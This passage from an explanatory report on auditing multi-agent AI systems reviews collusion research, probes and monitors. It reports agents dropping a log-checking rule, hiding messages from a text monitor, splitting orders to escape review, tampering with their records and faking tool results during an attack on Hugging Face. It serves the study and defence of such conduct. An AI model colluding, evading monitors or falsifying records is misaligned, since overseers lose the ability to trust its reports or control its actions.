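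Antitrust law generally requires an agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that this makes it unclear whether the law covers programs that raise prices when no human meant them to, or who would be liable.

Economists identify collusion by the firms' strategies. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes firms as colluding when each keeps its price high because the others would punish a cut. Two bakeries are colluding if each keeps its price high because the other would answer a cut with a deeper one, even if the owners have never spoken. If they charge too much because neither has noticed how many customers a lower price would bring, they are just making a mistake.

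*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a broader definition based on outcomes, under which algorithmic collusion happens whenever learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level and no human designed them to.

Much of the research on agents concerns committees and teams, where there are no prices. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) count two or more agents as colluding if they have communicated and then all act in a way that harms someone outside the group. Observing what another agent did earlier counts as communicating, so two pricing programs that react to each other's prices could qualify. Ideally, they would also require that removing one of the messages stops the harmful actions, but they dropped this condition because checking it means rerunning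 the episode without the message, which isn't always possible.

An agent's activations might well encode a deal or a plan to punish a competitor. But a high price is a property of the whole market, so it is less clear what sign of it an auditor would look for inside one agent.

### High prices without a deal

In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, two programs sold competing products and set their prices over and over. They couldn't communicate except through the prices. Each used *Q-learning*, a simple form of machine learning that keeps a table of numbers. The table has a row for every pair of prices the firms might have charged in the last round, and a column for every price the program could charge next. Each number estimates the profit that will follow, both now and later. After charging price *a* in situation *s* and earning profit π, the program updates one number:

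Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the prices a′ that the program could charge next, α controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on future profits. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 numbers.

The *competitive level* is the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. To measure how far profits rose above that level, the researchers calculated

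Δ = (π̄ − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm, π<sub>N</sub> the competitive profit and π<sub>M</sub> the profit if both firms acted as one monopolist. If those two benchmarks are £100 and £200, a profit of £180 gives Δ = 0.8. The programs ended up with values between 0.7 and 0.9, although they typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to settle.

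The programs kept these prices high by punishing each other's price cuts. The punishment lasted for a while, and then both programs gradually returned to the old price. When the programs had no memory of past prices, they could not punish each other, and profits stayed close to the competitive level. Profits also fell sharply when the programs gave little weight to the future.

Everything such a program has learned is in a table that can be inspected, which makes it a good place to look for a colluding state. Suppose both firms charged £1.80 in the last round. In the table's row for that case, the highest number might belong to £1.80, so the program charges £1.80 again. In the row where the competitor has just cut its price to £1.60, the highest number might belong to £1.50, which punishes the cut. Part of the scheme is therefore inside each program. But £1.80 is the best choice only because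 the competitor's table also contains a punishment; undercutting a competitor that never retaliated would be profitable. Cahyono (2026) notes in *Sticky Collusion* that Q-learning programs stop colluding when they face a new rival, because each has fitted its strategy to the old one.

#### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with agents based on GPT-4 and ran 42 simulations of 300 rounds each. They instructed the agents to maximize long-run profit but didn't suggest colluding or mention that the competitor was also a program. In each round, the model received recent prices and its own notes from the round before.

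Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. Under the version that repeated that profit was important, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower under the other version, which mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales volume. The main findings also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

The agents' notes affected their prices. The researchers reset the simulations to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much. The researchers also erased a separate file of insights in both experiments, but that can't explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other.

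The closest thing to a colluding state in these agents is a plan to avoid price wars, but a shopkeeper who has never colluded with anyone might have the same plan. The agents' prices did respond to each other, though. Under the instructions that stressed profit, an agent charged about 10 pence more when its competitor's price had been £1 higher in the previous round, compared with about 2 pence more under the other instructions. Finding this pattern requires both agents' prices over many rounds.

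Asking a model whether it would collude, or reading its reasoning, isn't a reliable way to find collusion. GPT-4 said, when asked, that it wouldn't help a seller collude. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models and found that honest reasoning didn't mean competitive pricing. The most collusive model accurately reported its cooperative intent. The model whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level.

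High prices can also arise without any punishment scheme. Calvano and colleagues discuss earlier simulations in which programs without memory ended up even further from competition than programs with memory, probably because they had failed to learn. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites a result about *no-regret* algorithms, which in the long run earn about as much as the best single price would have. If one firm uses any such algorithm and its competitor roughly maximizes profit against it, prices rise above the competitive level. All of these cases are collusion on the outcome definition, but an auditor who searched the programs for a common strategy would find something quite different in each case.

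### Agents that stop checking each other's work

Shi and colleagues built a setting that is closer to the approving agent's job. Two agents each check a piece of code, then decide whether to accept the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, and the channel carries only two rounds of 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject every time. The reward depends only on whether the verdict on the work was correct.

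According to *PROVE* (2026), the other agent's work is correct in 87% of episodes, so an agent that follows the rule usually learns that it should have accepted the work. In 93.6% of runs across ten models, the agents began to accept each other's work without the log, though nobody had instructed them to.

Cahyono saved 45 of these pairs once both agents had accepted unverified work twice, then restarted them under changed conditions. In one experiment, the reward stopped and a new agent with no memory replaced one of the two. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The new agent never did. The pair no longer colluded, because collusion requires both agents to accept, but the remaining agent's half of the behavior persisted.

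The experienced and new agents ran on the same model, so the difference was in their memories. Wiping both memories ended the collusion in every case. But if the reward continued, the new agent often learned to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with one experienced agent, and in 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents.

Another of Cahyono's experiments suggests that the experienced agent was not in a colluding state. When the channel was long enough for complete logs and one agent's work was deliberately faulty, the experienced agents accepted the work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they weren't covering for a partner. They had learned to accept a summary when the full log wasn't available, a bad habit that a reviewer can have without colluding with anyone.

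### How researchers score a probe

In these experiments, researchers inferred what was going on from behavior. A probe on the agents' activations might detect collusion before it affects anything.

To train a probe, researchers record activations from agents that collude and agents that don't, then find the direction in which the two groups differ most consistently. A new agent's score measures how far its activations lie in that direction. Suppose three colluding agents score 9, 7 and 4, and three honest agents score 6, 3 and 2. There are nine possible pairs of a colluder and an honest agent, and the colluder scores higher in all except 4 against 6. The probe's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs in which the colluder scores higher, here 8/9 or about 0.89. A perfect probe gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5 on average.

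AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks agents. Using the probe as an alarm also requires choosing a threshold. Here, any threshold low enough to catch all three colluders also flags the honest agent that scored 6. Researchers therefore often report how many colluders a probe catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of honest cases.

### Combining scores across a group

Rose and colleagues tested probes on committees of four agents that had to choose between two options. In half the runs, two of the agents received instructions to steer the vote toward the worse option and a private channel to plan it in. The researchers trained a probe on these committees, then combined the four agents' scores into a single score for the group. Two of their methods are simple:

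- **Peak Suspicion** takes the highest score.
- **Deception Split** takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.

A committee with scores of 9, 8, 2 and 1 gets 9 under the first method and 7 under the second. A committee with scores of 9, 2, 2 and 2 also gets 9 under the first method but 3.5 under the second.

Neither method is best in general. A monitor that knew exactly how scores were distributed with and without collusion could use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to construct the best possible test. But a monitor usually doesn't know which agents are colluding. Among four agents there are 11 possible groups of two or more, and among eight there are 247. A test that is good at spotting one extreme score may miss a slight rise in several. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best against every possible group and think there probably isn't one, though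 they don't prove it.

The probes were then applied to new tasks without retraining. In one, a blackjack game, two players coordinated by hiding messages in ordinary conversation, which a monitor that reads only the text can easily miss. For each of four models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on this game. However, the best method differed between models and tasks, and a company would have to choose one in advance.

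Other tasks were harder, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 10 runs in 10,000 involved collusion, this method would flag about 4 of them, along with about 100 honest runs.

The probes did worst on collusion that nobody had instructed. When Rose and colleagues tested them in Shi and colleagues' setting, three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the other two scored 0.64 and 0.73. The labels may be part of the problem. They counted a round as collusive if at least one agent was colluding, although their own definition requires at least two. The agents may also have only become less strict, with no secret plan for the probes to detect.

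### Agents that received the instruction and refused

In the committee experiments, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction rather than the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

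They ran 2,500 committee discussions with three to eight agents each, mostly reusing Rose and colleagues' scenarios. Each refuser's context contained the colluders' instruction and invitation word for word, plus a note that the refuser had decided not to go along. Nearly all the refusers then declined in the private channel. Other agents had a private channel and an honest reason to use it.

A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, about the same as guessing. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe that had refusers among its honest examples, and it reached 1.00. That probe could have been detecting the refusal note, so they ran the same messages through the model again without the instruction, the note or the private messages, and the AUROC fell to 0.61.

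The size of the drop varied, with scores falling to 0.75 on a second task, in which agents reviewed code, and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two other models. Removing part of the context could also lower the score by itself, because it gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on. The instruction therefore seems to account for most but not all of what the probe detects.

Some agents told to collude made no private deal and didn't vote for the worse option. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the stronger probe still flagged 59% of the runs with these agents, compared with 90% of the runs in which agents acted on the instruction. A company might want to know about both kinds of run, but a monitor that can't distinguish them isn't measuring who colluded.

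#### Reading the result of the vote

Detection results also depend on whether a monitor scores a discussion before or after the vote. Some evaluations, including Rose and colleagues' main one, score it after. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that flags a discussion if anyone voted for the colluders' option then has an AUROC of 0.990 for successful collusion, without any access to the model. Before the vote, the same rule detects nothing. Language models that judged the discussions from their text scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

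To detect an agreement to collude, a monitor has to work before the vote. If it scores well only after the vote, it is detecting the outcome of the collusion. The public discussion often helps little before the vote, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had yet argued publicly for the worse option.

### Evidence that the decision is there too

The agents that refused hadn't decided anything, because the note in their context told them what they had decided. Mohsin and Rahman therefore gave other agents the instruction and added a sentence saying that the agents could choose. Of these, 1,802 joined in and 560 refused. Since they all had the same instruction, a probe trained to separate the two groups couldn't rely on the instruction to tell them apart.

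This probe distinguished joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 in scenarios it hadn't seen. When the researchers applied it to the original colluders and refusers, with the instruction removed, it reached 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other probe. This is good evidence that activations contain information about the decision itself, but the probe isn't yet a good alarm. Even the best version caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and training on more choices didn't help. Its worst false alarms were for agents that coordinated honestly, so it may partly detect agreeing with someone in private.

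In another experiment, no agent received an instruction. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the replies of agents that had colluded, with the instruction deleted, and another on the replies of honest agents. In a pilot, agents running on the first copy voted for the worse option 96% of the time, and agents running on the second never did. The stronger of the earlier probes separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, so it can't be detecting only an instruction in the context. It did nearly as well on messages written before any of these agents had argued for the worse option in public.

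This test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe might have detected how the colluders' replies were written rather than a goal. At its original threshold, the probe also flagged 21% of the runs with the honestly trained copy. Still, training can evidently give a model a collusive tendency that shows in its activations when its context contains no trace of collusion.

Finally, Mohsin and Rahman edited the activations. Erasing the probe's direction while colluders wrote their messages lowered their success rate from 41% to 26%, but erasing a random direction didn't. Adding the direction to refusers never made them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text. The direction therefore meets the *inhibit* condition of Craver and colleagues' test for the parts of a mechanism, but not the *stimulate* condition. The colluders' model seems to use whatever the direction encodes, but that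 isn't enough to produce collusion. Mohsin and Rahman interpret the direction as mostly encoding that the model has a collusive goal and hasn't refused it.

### An alarm for unusual activations

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, proposed a detector that needs no examples of attacks to learn what normal activity looks like. They average the activations of many normal agents to get a typical pattern, μ. For a new agent with activations *h*, they calculate

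δ = 1 − cos(h, μ).

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns point in the same direction, so δ is 0 for a perfectly typical agent and higher for less typical ones. The detector flags an agent whose δ exceeds a threshold. Its F1 score was 0.94, compared with 0.72 for methods that analyze the network of messages between agents. F1 has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms.

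The original code wasn't available, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detector from its description. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of the agents that coordinated honestly, and 19% of ordinary agents with no special instructions.

Xu and colleagues wanted to find agents that had received harmful prompts or messages, so it's reasonable for their detector to flag an agent that received one and resisted. Flagging the honest coordinators is a bigger problem, because their context contained nothing harmful. The detector seems to respond to anything unusual.

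The table brings together the AUROC figures for the main comparisons in Mohsin and Rahman's study.

| Agents to tell apart | Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | Probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers | Rebuilt version of Xu and colleagues' detector | 0.57 |
| Colluders and refusers | Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 1.00 |
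| The same, with the instruction removed | Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 0.61 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | Probe trained on free choices | 0.73 |
| Agents trained on colluders' replies and on honest replies | Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 0.995 |

### What comparing the agents adds

A single agent's activations can show that it has been told to collude or has a collusive goal, and to some extent whether it has decided to collude. This supports the narrow view of why one committee member argues for the worse option, since the instruction is in that member's context and editing the activations that show its goal makes the attempt less likely to succeed.

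Collusion takes at least two agents, but these scores don't require a second one. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, which had no refusers or other agents that resemble colluders, a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00. It also flagged every "colluder" that had no partners, so it was evidently detecting something about individual agents.

Combining scores doesn't necessarily fix this. Peak Suspicion and Deception Split both start by scoring each agent separately. If two agents had separately received the same instruction and never communicated, both methods would probably still flag them as a colluding pair.

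Another of Rose and colleagues' methods, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other. It and a method that used the full activations of all the agents did better than chance on uninstructed collusion. The other three methods, which used only the agents' individual scores, did not. Uninstructed collusion might show up in how agents' activations are related, or full activations might just contain more information than one number per agent. Either way, similar activations don't prove contact, since agents that run on the same model or have the same task can also have similar activations.

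Comparing what agents do is often more informative than examining one alone. Cahyono's experienced agent accepted unverified work with or without a partner that did the same, so only the two verdicts together show whether a pair is colluding. For prices, the comparison may have to include other markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a study of German gas stations in areas with only two competitors. Margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. An auditor who examined the software at one station could not tell whether its competitor had also adopted it.

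The wide view is more convincing for outcomes like these. The high price depends on how the programs respond to each other, which they do through prices that both can observe. Those prices are outside both programs, but they change during the run and affect what happens next, much like the messages on the agents' message board at OpenAI.

Some facts, such as whether messages between agents caused their harmful behavior, can't be found in an agent's activations or by comparing agents. Two agents may exchange messages and then both do something harmful, but they might have done it anyway. To find out, someone has to rerun the episode without the messages, a condition that Rose and colleagues dropped from their definition.

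Whether a price is too high also depends on costs and on what customers would pay elsewhere. Fish and colleagues' agents knew their own costs but not how demand depended on prices, so the competitive price wasn't in their context. The researchers could calculate it because they had designed the market. In a real market, an auditor with complete access to both agents would still have to work out the competitive price.

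## What an audit of a whole agent system requires

An auditor who read every activation in the purchasing company's two models would still know little about the stored note, the scaffold's code or what the agents pass to each other. Auditing the whole system means examining all of these together with the models. Researchers have worked out how to do parts of this, mostly in 2026, but even the best attempts are incomplete.

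### Naming the behavior and the system

An audit needs a question more specific than "Is the system safe?", such as "Can a request for more than £500 lead to payment without a person seeing the total?" This question starts at the request, ends at the payment and has a yes-or-no answer, so it can be tested. Agreeing on the question before anyone sees the results also makes it harder for a developer or company to switch to an easier one later.

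The auditor also has to say which system the answer covers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed HarnessAudit, a method for auditing agents as they carry out tasks, and their definition of a system makes a useful checklist:

H = (A, T, R, Π, Φ, Σ)

A is the set of agents, T is the set of tools they use, and R is the set of files and other resources they work on. Π is the set of rules about who may use what, Φ is the set of rules about what information agents may share, and Σ is the way they delegate, confirm and check work. Filling in this list can reveal a problem before any testing. For example, an auditor who wrote down what the approving agent receives would notice that it gets orders but never the requests behind them. The list should also have a separate entry for memory because of how much it affects agents.

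Safety engineers have worked in a similar way since about 1950. McDermid and colleagues explain that these engineers start from a *hazard*, a situation that could cause harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. They work down from the hazard to the faults that could cause it, and up from each part's possible failures to their effects. They analyze a system for a particular use, because the same humanoid robot poses different risks to frail people in a care home and to maintenance staff in a factory. More recently, they have also asked whether a system is safe when everything works as intended, a question that suits the purchasing system because nothing in it broke.

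These methods are harder to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody knows all its uses in advance. Engineers sometimes analyze a part without knowing what system it will go into, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor. One of them advised on a motor that might drive every wheel of a car or only the rear ones, and covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analyzing one design. A language model has far more uses than a motor, and engineers understand much less about how it fails. Safety engineering is therefore a better guide to auditing the purchasing system than to auditing the model inside it.

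### Recording what was running

If the company changed its model in September and rewrote the note in October, an auditor needs to know which version of the system spent the money. For each run, the company should therefore record the exact model and its settings, the scaffold's code, the contents of memory before and after, everyone's permissions, and the same details for any connected agent.

HarnessAudit does this well for simulated systems. A single file specifies the agents, their instructions, their tools and the rules, and the simulated services start in the same state every time. A live system is harder to reproduce because its memory changes from session to session and the supplier can change its website at any time. But it is easy to save a copy of the memory before each run.

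Filling gaps afterwards takes much more work, as Wijk and colleagues found when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The transcripts they received didn't give the time of each action, so they had to look for moments when an agent had happened to check the time, then estimate the times in between. In a test of this method, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off.

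The agents shouldn't be able to edit these records, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with theirs. HarnessAudit collects its evidence through channels that the agents can't manipulate, and it hides the scoring rules from them until the run ends.

### Reading whole trajectories

A system can give a good final answer after opening files it wasn't permitted to open. HarnessAudit, by Liu and colleagues, tests for this with 210 tasks in eight domains, including finance, healthcare, legal compliance and software engineering. Each task starts with an innocent request and includes plausible files or records that are off limits. After each run, HarnessAudit checks whether the agents kept to their permissions and took valid steps. For half the tasks, it also checks how they handle hidden instructions, ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

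The researchers tested ten configurations. Seven put different models in the same scaffold, OpenClaw, and the other three used scaffolds made by the models' own developers. Each configuration received an overall score between 0 and 1:

score = safety × (0.7 × completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability)

The overall score multiplies safety by everything else, so a system can't make up for broken rules by finishing more work. The table shows five of the ten configurations.

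| Model | Scaffold | Completion | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, although it completed fewer tasks than most models. (The best score is 0.32 in the paper's text, but 0.41 in its results table and by its formula.) Moving each model from OpenClaw to its developer's own scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 safer and GPT-5.4 less safe, so an audit of either model in one scaffold would be a poor guide to its safety in the other.

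Agents seldom chose an obviously wrong tool. More often they used a reasonable tool on the wrong file or record. Teams did worse than single agents, with a safety score for tool use of 0.64 compared with 0.91. Team members usually contacted only permitted colleagues, but they often shared information they shouldn't have. Some of the gap between teams and single agents may come from the length of the runs, because the scores for tools and resources depend on the number of violations and a longer run has more chances to produce them.

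Simple checks against the rules determined most of these scores, but GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, graded the more open-ended parts.

#### Predicting a violation from earlier steps

A complete record also makes it possible to step in before a run goes wrong. SafetyDrift, the method that Dhodapkar and Pishori tested on 357 runs, tracks the most sensitive data an agent has accessed so far (five levels), the most powerful tool it has used (four levels), and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). It sorts the 60 possible combinations into five levels of risk, from "safe" to "violated".

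The researchers then estimated how often agents move from one risk level to another in a single step. If P is the table of these probabilities, the chance that an agent at level *i* will commit a violation within *h* steps is

[P<sup>h</sup>]<sub>i, violated</sub>,

the matching entry after multiplying the table by itself *h* times. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In debugging tasks, the chance was below 5% from any level.

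On 72 new runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 with violations, with an average of 3.7 steps' warning, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 without. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 and wrongly flagged 13.

However, much of this success may come from knowing what kind of task the agent has. The monitor uses a separate table for each of four kinds of task, and nearly all the violations occurred in two of them, communication and data handling. Across all 357 runs, flagging every task of those two kinds without looking at any steps would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). Those rates are about as good as the monitor's.

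Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This follows from their model, in which the risk levels allow no permanent escape from danger and a violation can't be undone. With even a 1% chance of a violation at each step, the chance of at least one in 500 steps is over 99%.

Still, a running total is the right idea for the purchasing system. A monitor that added up the orders from each request would reach £960 after the second order and could hold that order for a person to review, but somebody would first have to realize that the total matters.

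#### Linking runs and finding enough readers

HarnessAudit and SafetyDrift treat each run separately, so neither would connect a note written in June to an order placed in July. Wijk and colleagues made such connections at OpenAI by tracing messages on the agents' board to the agents that wrote and read them. The purchasing company could do this more easily by giving each note a number and recording which run wrote it and which runs loaded it.

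People can't read all of this material. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The team spent about $400,000 in free computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third described a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious.

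GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. This risks what safety engineers call a *common mode failure*, in which two supposedly separate parts fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues think that using one AI to check another is prone to this unless the two are different models with different training data. An auditor can reduce the risk by using another developer's model to read the material and checking a random sample by hand, though Wijk and colleagues found the material hard to check.

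### Changing parts of the system

A trajectory records only what happened, so to find out what would have happened without the note, an auditor has to rerun the request with the memory cleared, with a different model, or with one agent cut off from the others. Cahyono's experiments on pairs of reviewers, which restarted saved agents after wiping a memory or replacing a partner, are a good small example.

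Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. That was a reasonable precaution, but it left them with records of the agents' behavior and no way to run experiments. Companies could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the model that auditors can run in isolation.

Each part of the purchasing system that an auditor can switch on or off, such as a note, tool, check or agent, doubles the number of possible configurations. If the system has 20 such parts, it has 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 configurations. Running each one 100 times at £1 a run would cost about £105 million, while the spending under investigation is £1,400.

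But 20 parts form only 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. An auditor could test the normal system, then switch off each part alone, then each pair. That takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 configurations and costs £21,100.

Testing pairs would reveal that two approving agents back each other up. It would miss a warning about delays that appears in three places, such as a note, a summary of past orders and the description of the ordering tool, because switching off any two would leave the third. There are 1,140 sets of three, so testing those as well would cost another £114,000. Safety engineers deliberately add backups so that no single failure causes harm, but these backups make a system harder to understand by removing parts.

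An auditor who switches parts on and off also learns little about the effects of wording, timing or the number of agents. A note may affect behavior only after the agent has rewritten it several times. An auditor who removed two of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board would probably have seen no change.

Trajectories can help an auditor choose what to test. If only six of the 20 parts handled the £1,400 request, the auditor can try all 64 combinations of those six for £6,400. Those six won't include a backup that wasn't needed that day, so the auditor may also want to ask the engineers which parts can stand in for each other.

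### Estimating what the audit missed

If an auditor sends 300 large spending requests and a person reviews every one, the system could still let around 1% of such requests through unreviewed. At that rate, all 300 would be reviewed about 5% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million with the same confidence, the auditor would need about three million requests, all of them reviewed. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of request the auditor thought of.

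Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how much existing safety tests overlook. Their method, SafeAudit, has four steps:

1. For each case in an existing test, a language model writes a rule that would have prevented the unsafe behavior.
2. The researchers reduce these to a short list that still covers the original cases.
3. Another part of the method generates new cases by working through possible sequences of tool calls and varying the user and the situation.
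4. The agent attempts the new cases with the rules added to its instructions. Any case that is still unsafe counts as uncovered.

For example, a test in which an agent places a single £1,400 order might produce the rule "You must not place an order above the limit without review." An agent could follow that rule and still split the order into smaller ones, so the split order would count as uncovered.

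Across three existing tests and 12 simulated environments, SafeAudit found that the tests left more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered. That figure is a share of the cases SafeAudit generated, not of everything that might go wrong, which nobody can list. The uncovered share kept rising as SafeAudit generated more cases. Some cases may have counted as uncovered because the model ignored a relevant rule, which is more likely with small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, the kind used in the main experiments. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety.

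An auditor can also estimate how much evidence is missing. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators picked 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that about 30% of the activity was covered.

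OpenAI then supplied the transcripts of agents that had used the main board. This time, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and probably the right agent for six more. They concluded that the final set contained just over 90% of the activity on the board. They discovered only with this set that agents had successfully faked some of the tool results in their own transcripts.

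This check works because the messages came from a different source than the transcripts. The purchasing company could similarly choose 100 payments from its bank statement and look for the run behind each one.

### Repeating the audit

Audit results can go out of date as soon as the company changes its model or rewrites a note. In a system with 20 parts, changing one affects 19 of the 190 pairs, so an auditor need not repeat most of the pair tests. But replacing the model may change how the system responds to almost everything else, which probably calls for a new audit.

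McDermid and colleagues point out that safety engineers have traditionally focused on the decision to deploy a system and paid less attention to later updates. AI developers update their models much faster, so the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, has to keep changing. McDermid and colleagues propose building it in sections, with one argument about the general-purpose model and another about the system that uses it. A company that replaced its approving agent could then revise the second argument and keep the first. It would still need to check each argument's assumptions about the other, given how differently GPT-5.4 behaved in two scaffolds.

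Nobody can repeat a full audit every time an agent writes a note. A sensible compromise would be to send the same few test requests every week and run a larger audit whenever the model, scaffold or permissions change.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month, rather than at each company's model releases. Fixed dates make it obvious when an assessment needs repeating.

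### What outside evaluators have been able to see

Most of this work requires access that outsiders don't normally have. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the older arrangement, in which outside groups test early versions of a model before its release. These groups tested GPT-5 for abilities such as deceiving people, evading oversight and working independently for long periods.

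Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, says some of the most serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally before release. Many also depend on the procedures and controls around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use. Apollo adds that testing at that late stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

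Wijk and colleagues had far better access than most outsiders, but they had only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. Their agreement covered seven questions and left out how training had produced the behavior, how well the safeguards worked and whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators could say whether they thought anything important was missing.

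METR took no payment for the work apart from the credits. But the investigators admit that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission points to a weakness of audits that companies can refuse.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the relevant information is too sensitive to publish, so Anthropic wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can remove certain kinds of information from them, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal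 AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and office space. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the outside groups. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. The staff will look at training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and may explain publicly what limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week project to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviors such as deception.

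OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the actual program much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but still welcomes the program and considers all four groups good choices.

These arrangements are a big improvement on testing a finished model. But they cover only the companies that develop models, and most agent systems belong to somebody else. An evaluator with an office at Anthropic or OpenAI can't see the purchasing company's note, its £500 rule or its approving agent. A full audit would need both the developer and the customer to cooperate.

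### Why it makes sense to start with the model

Finding a fault in a model before release helps every company that uses the model, and would cost much less than auditing a thousand customers' scaffolds. The choice of model also makes a large difference, as Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates showed.

Starting there is also practical because the rest of the audit depends on records of what agents did, and often on other models to read those records. If a model tends to fake its tool results, an auditor should know that before relying on its transcripts.

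An audit of the model can also give later auditors something specific to look for. If the audit shows that complaints about delays lead the model to split orders, a customer could search its own notes for such complaints. The developer could list this tendency in the model's conditions of use, much as a medicine's leaflet lists the drugs to avoid taking with it.

A model audit still isn't enough, because both of the company's models could pass it while the unreviewed spending continued.

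### Where an audit may stop

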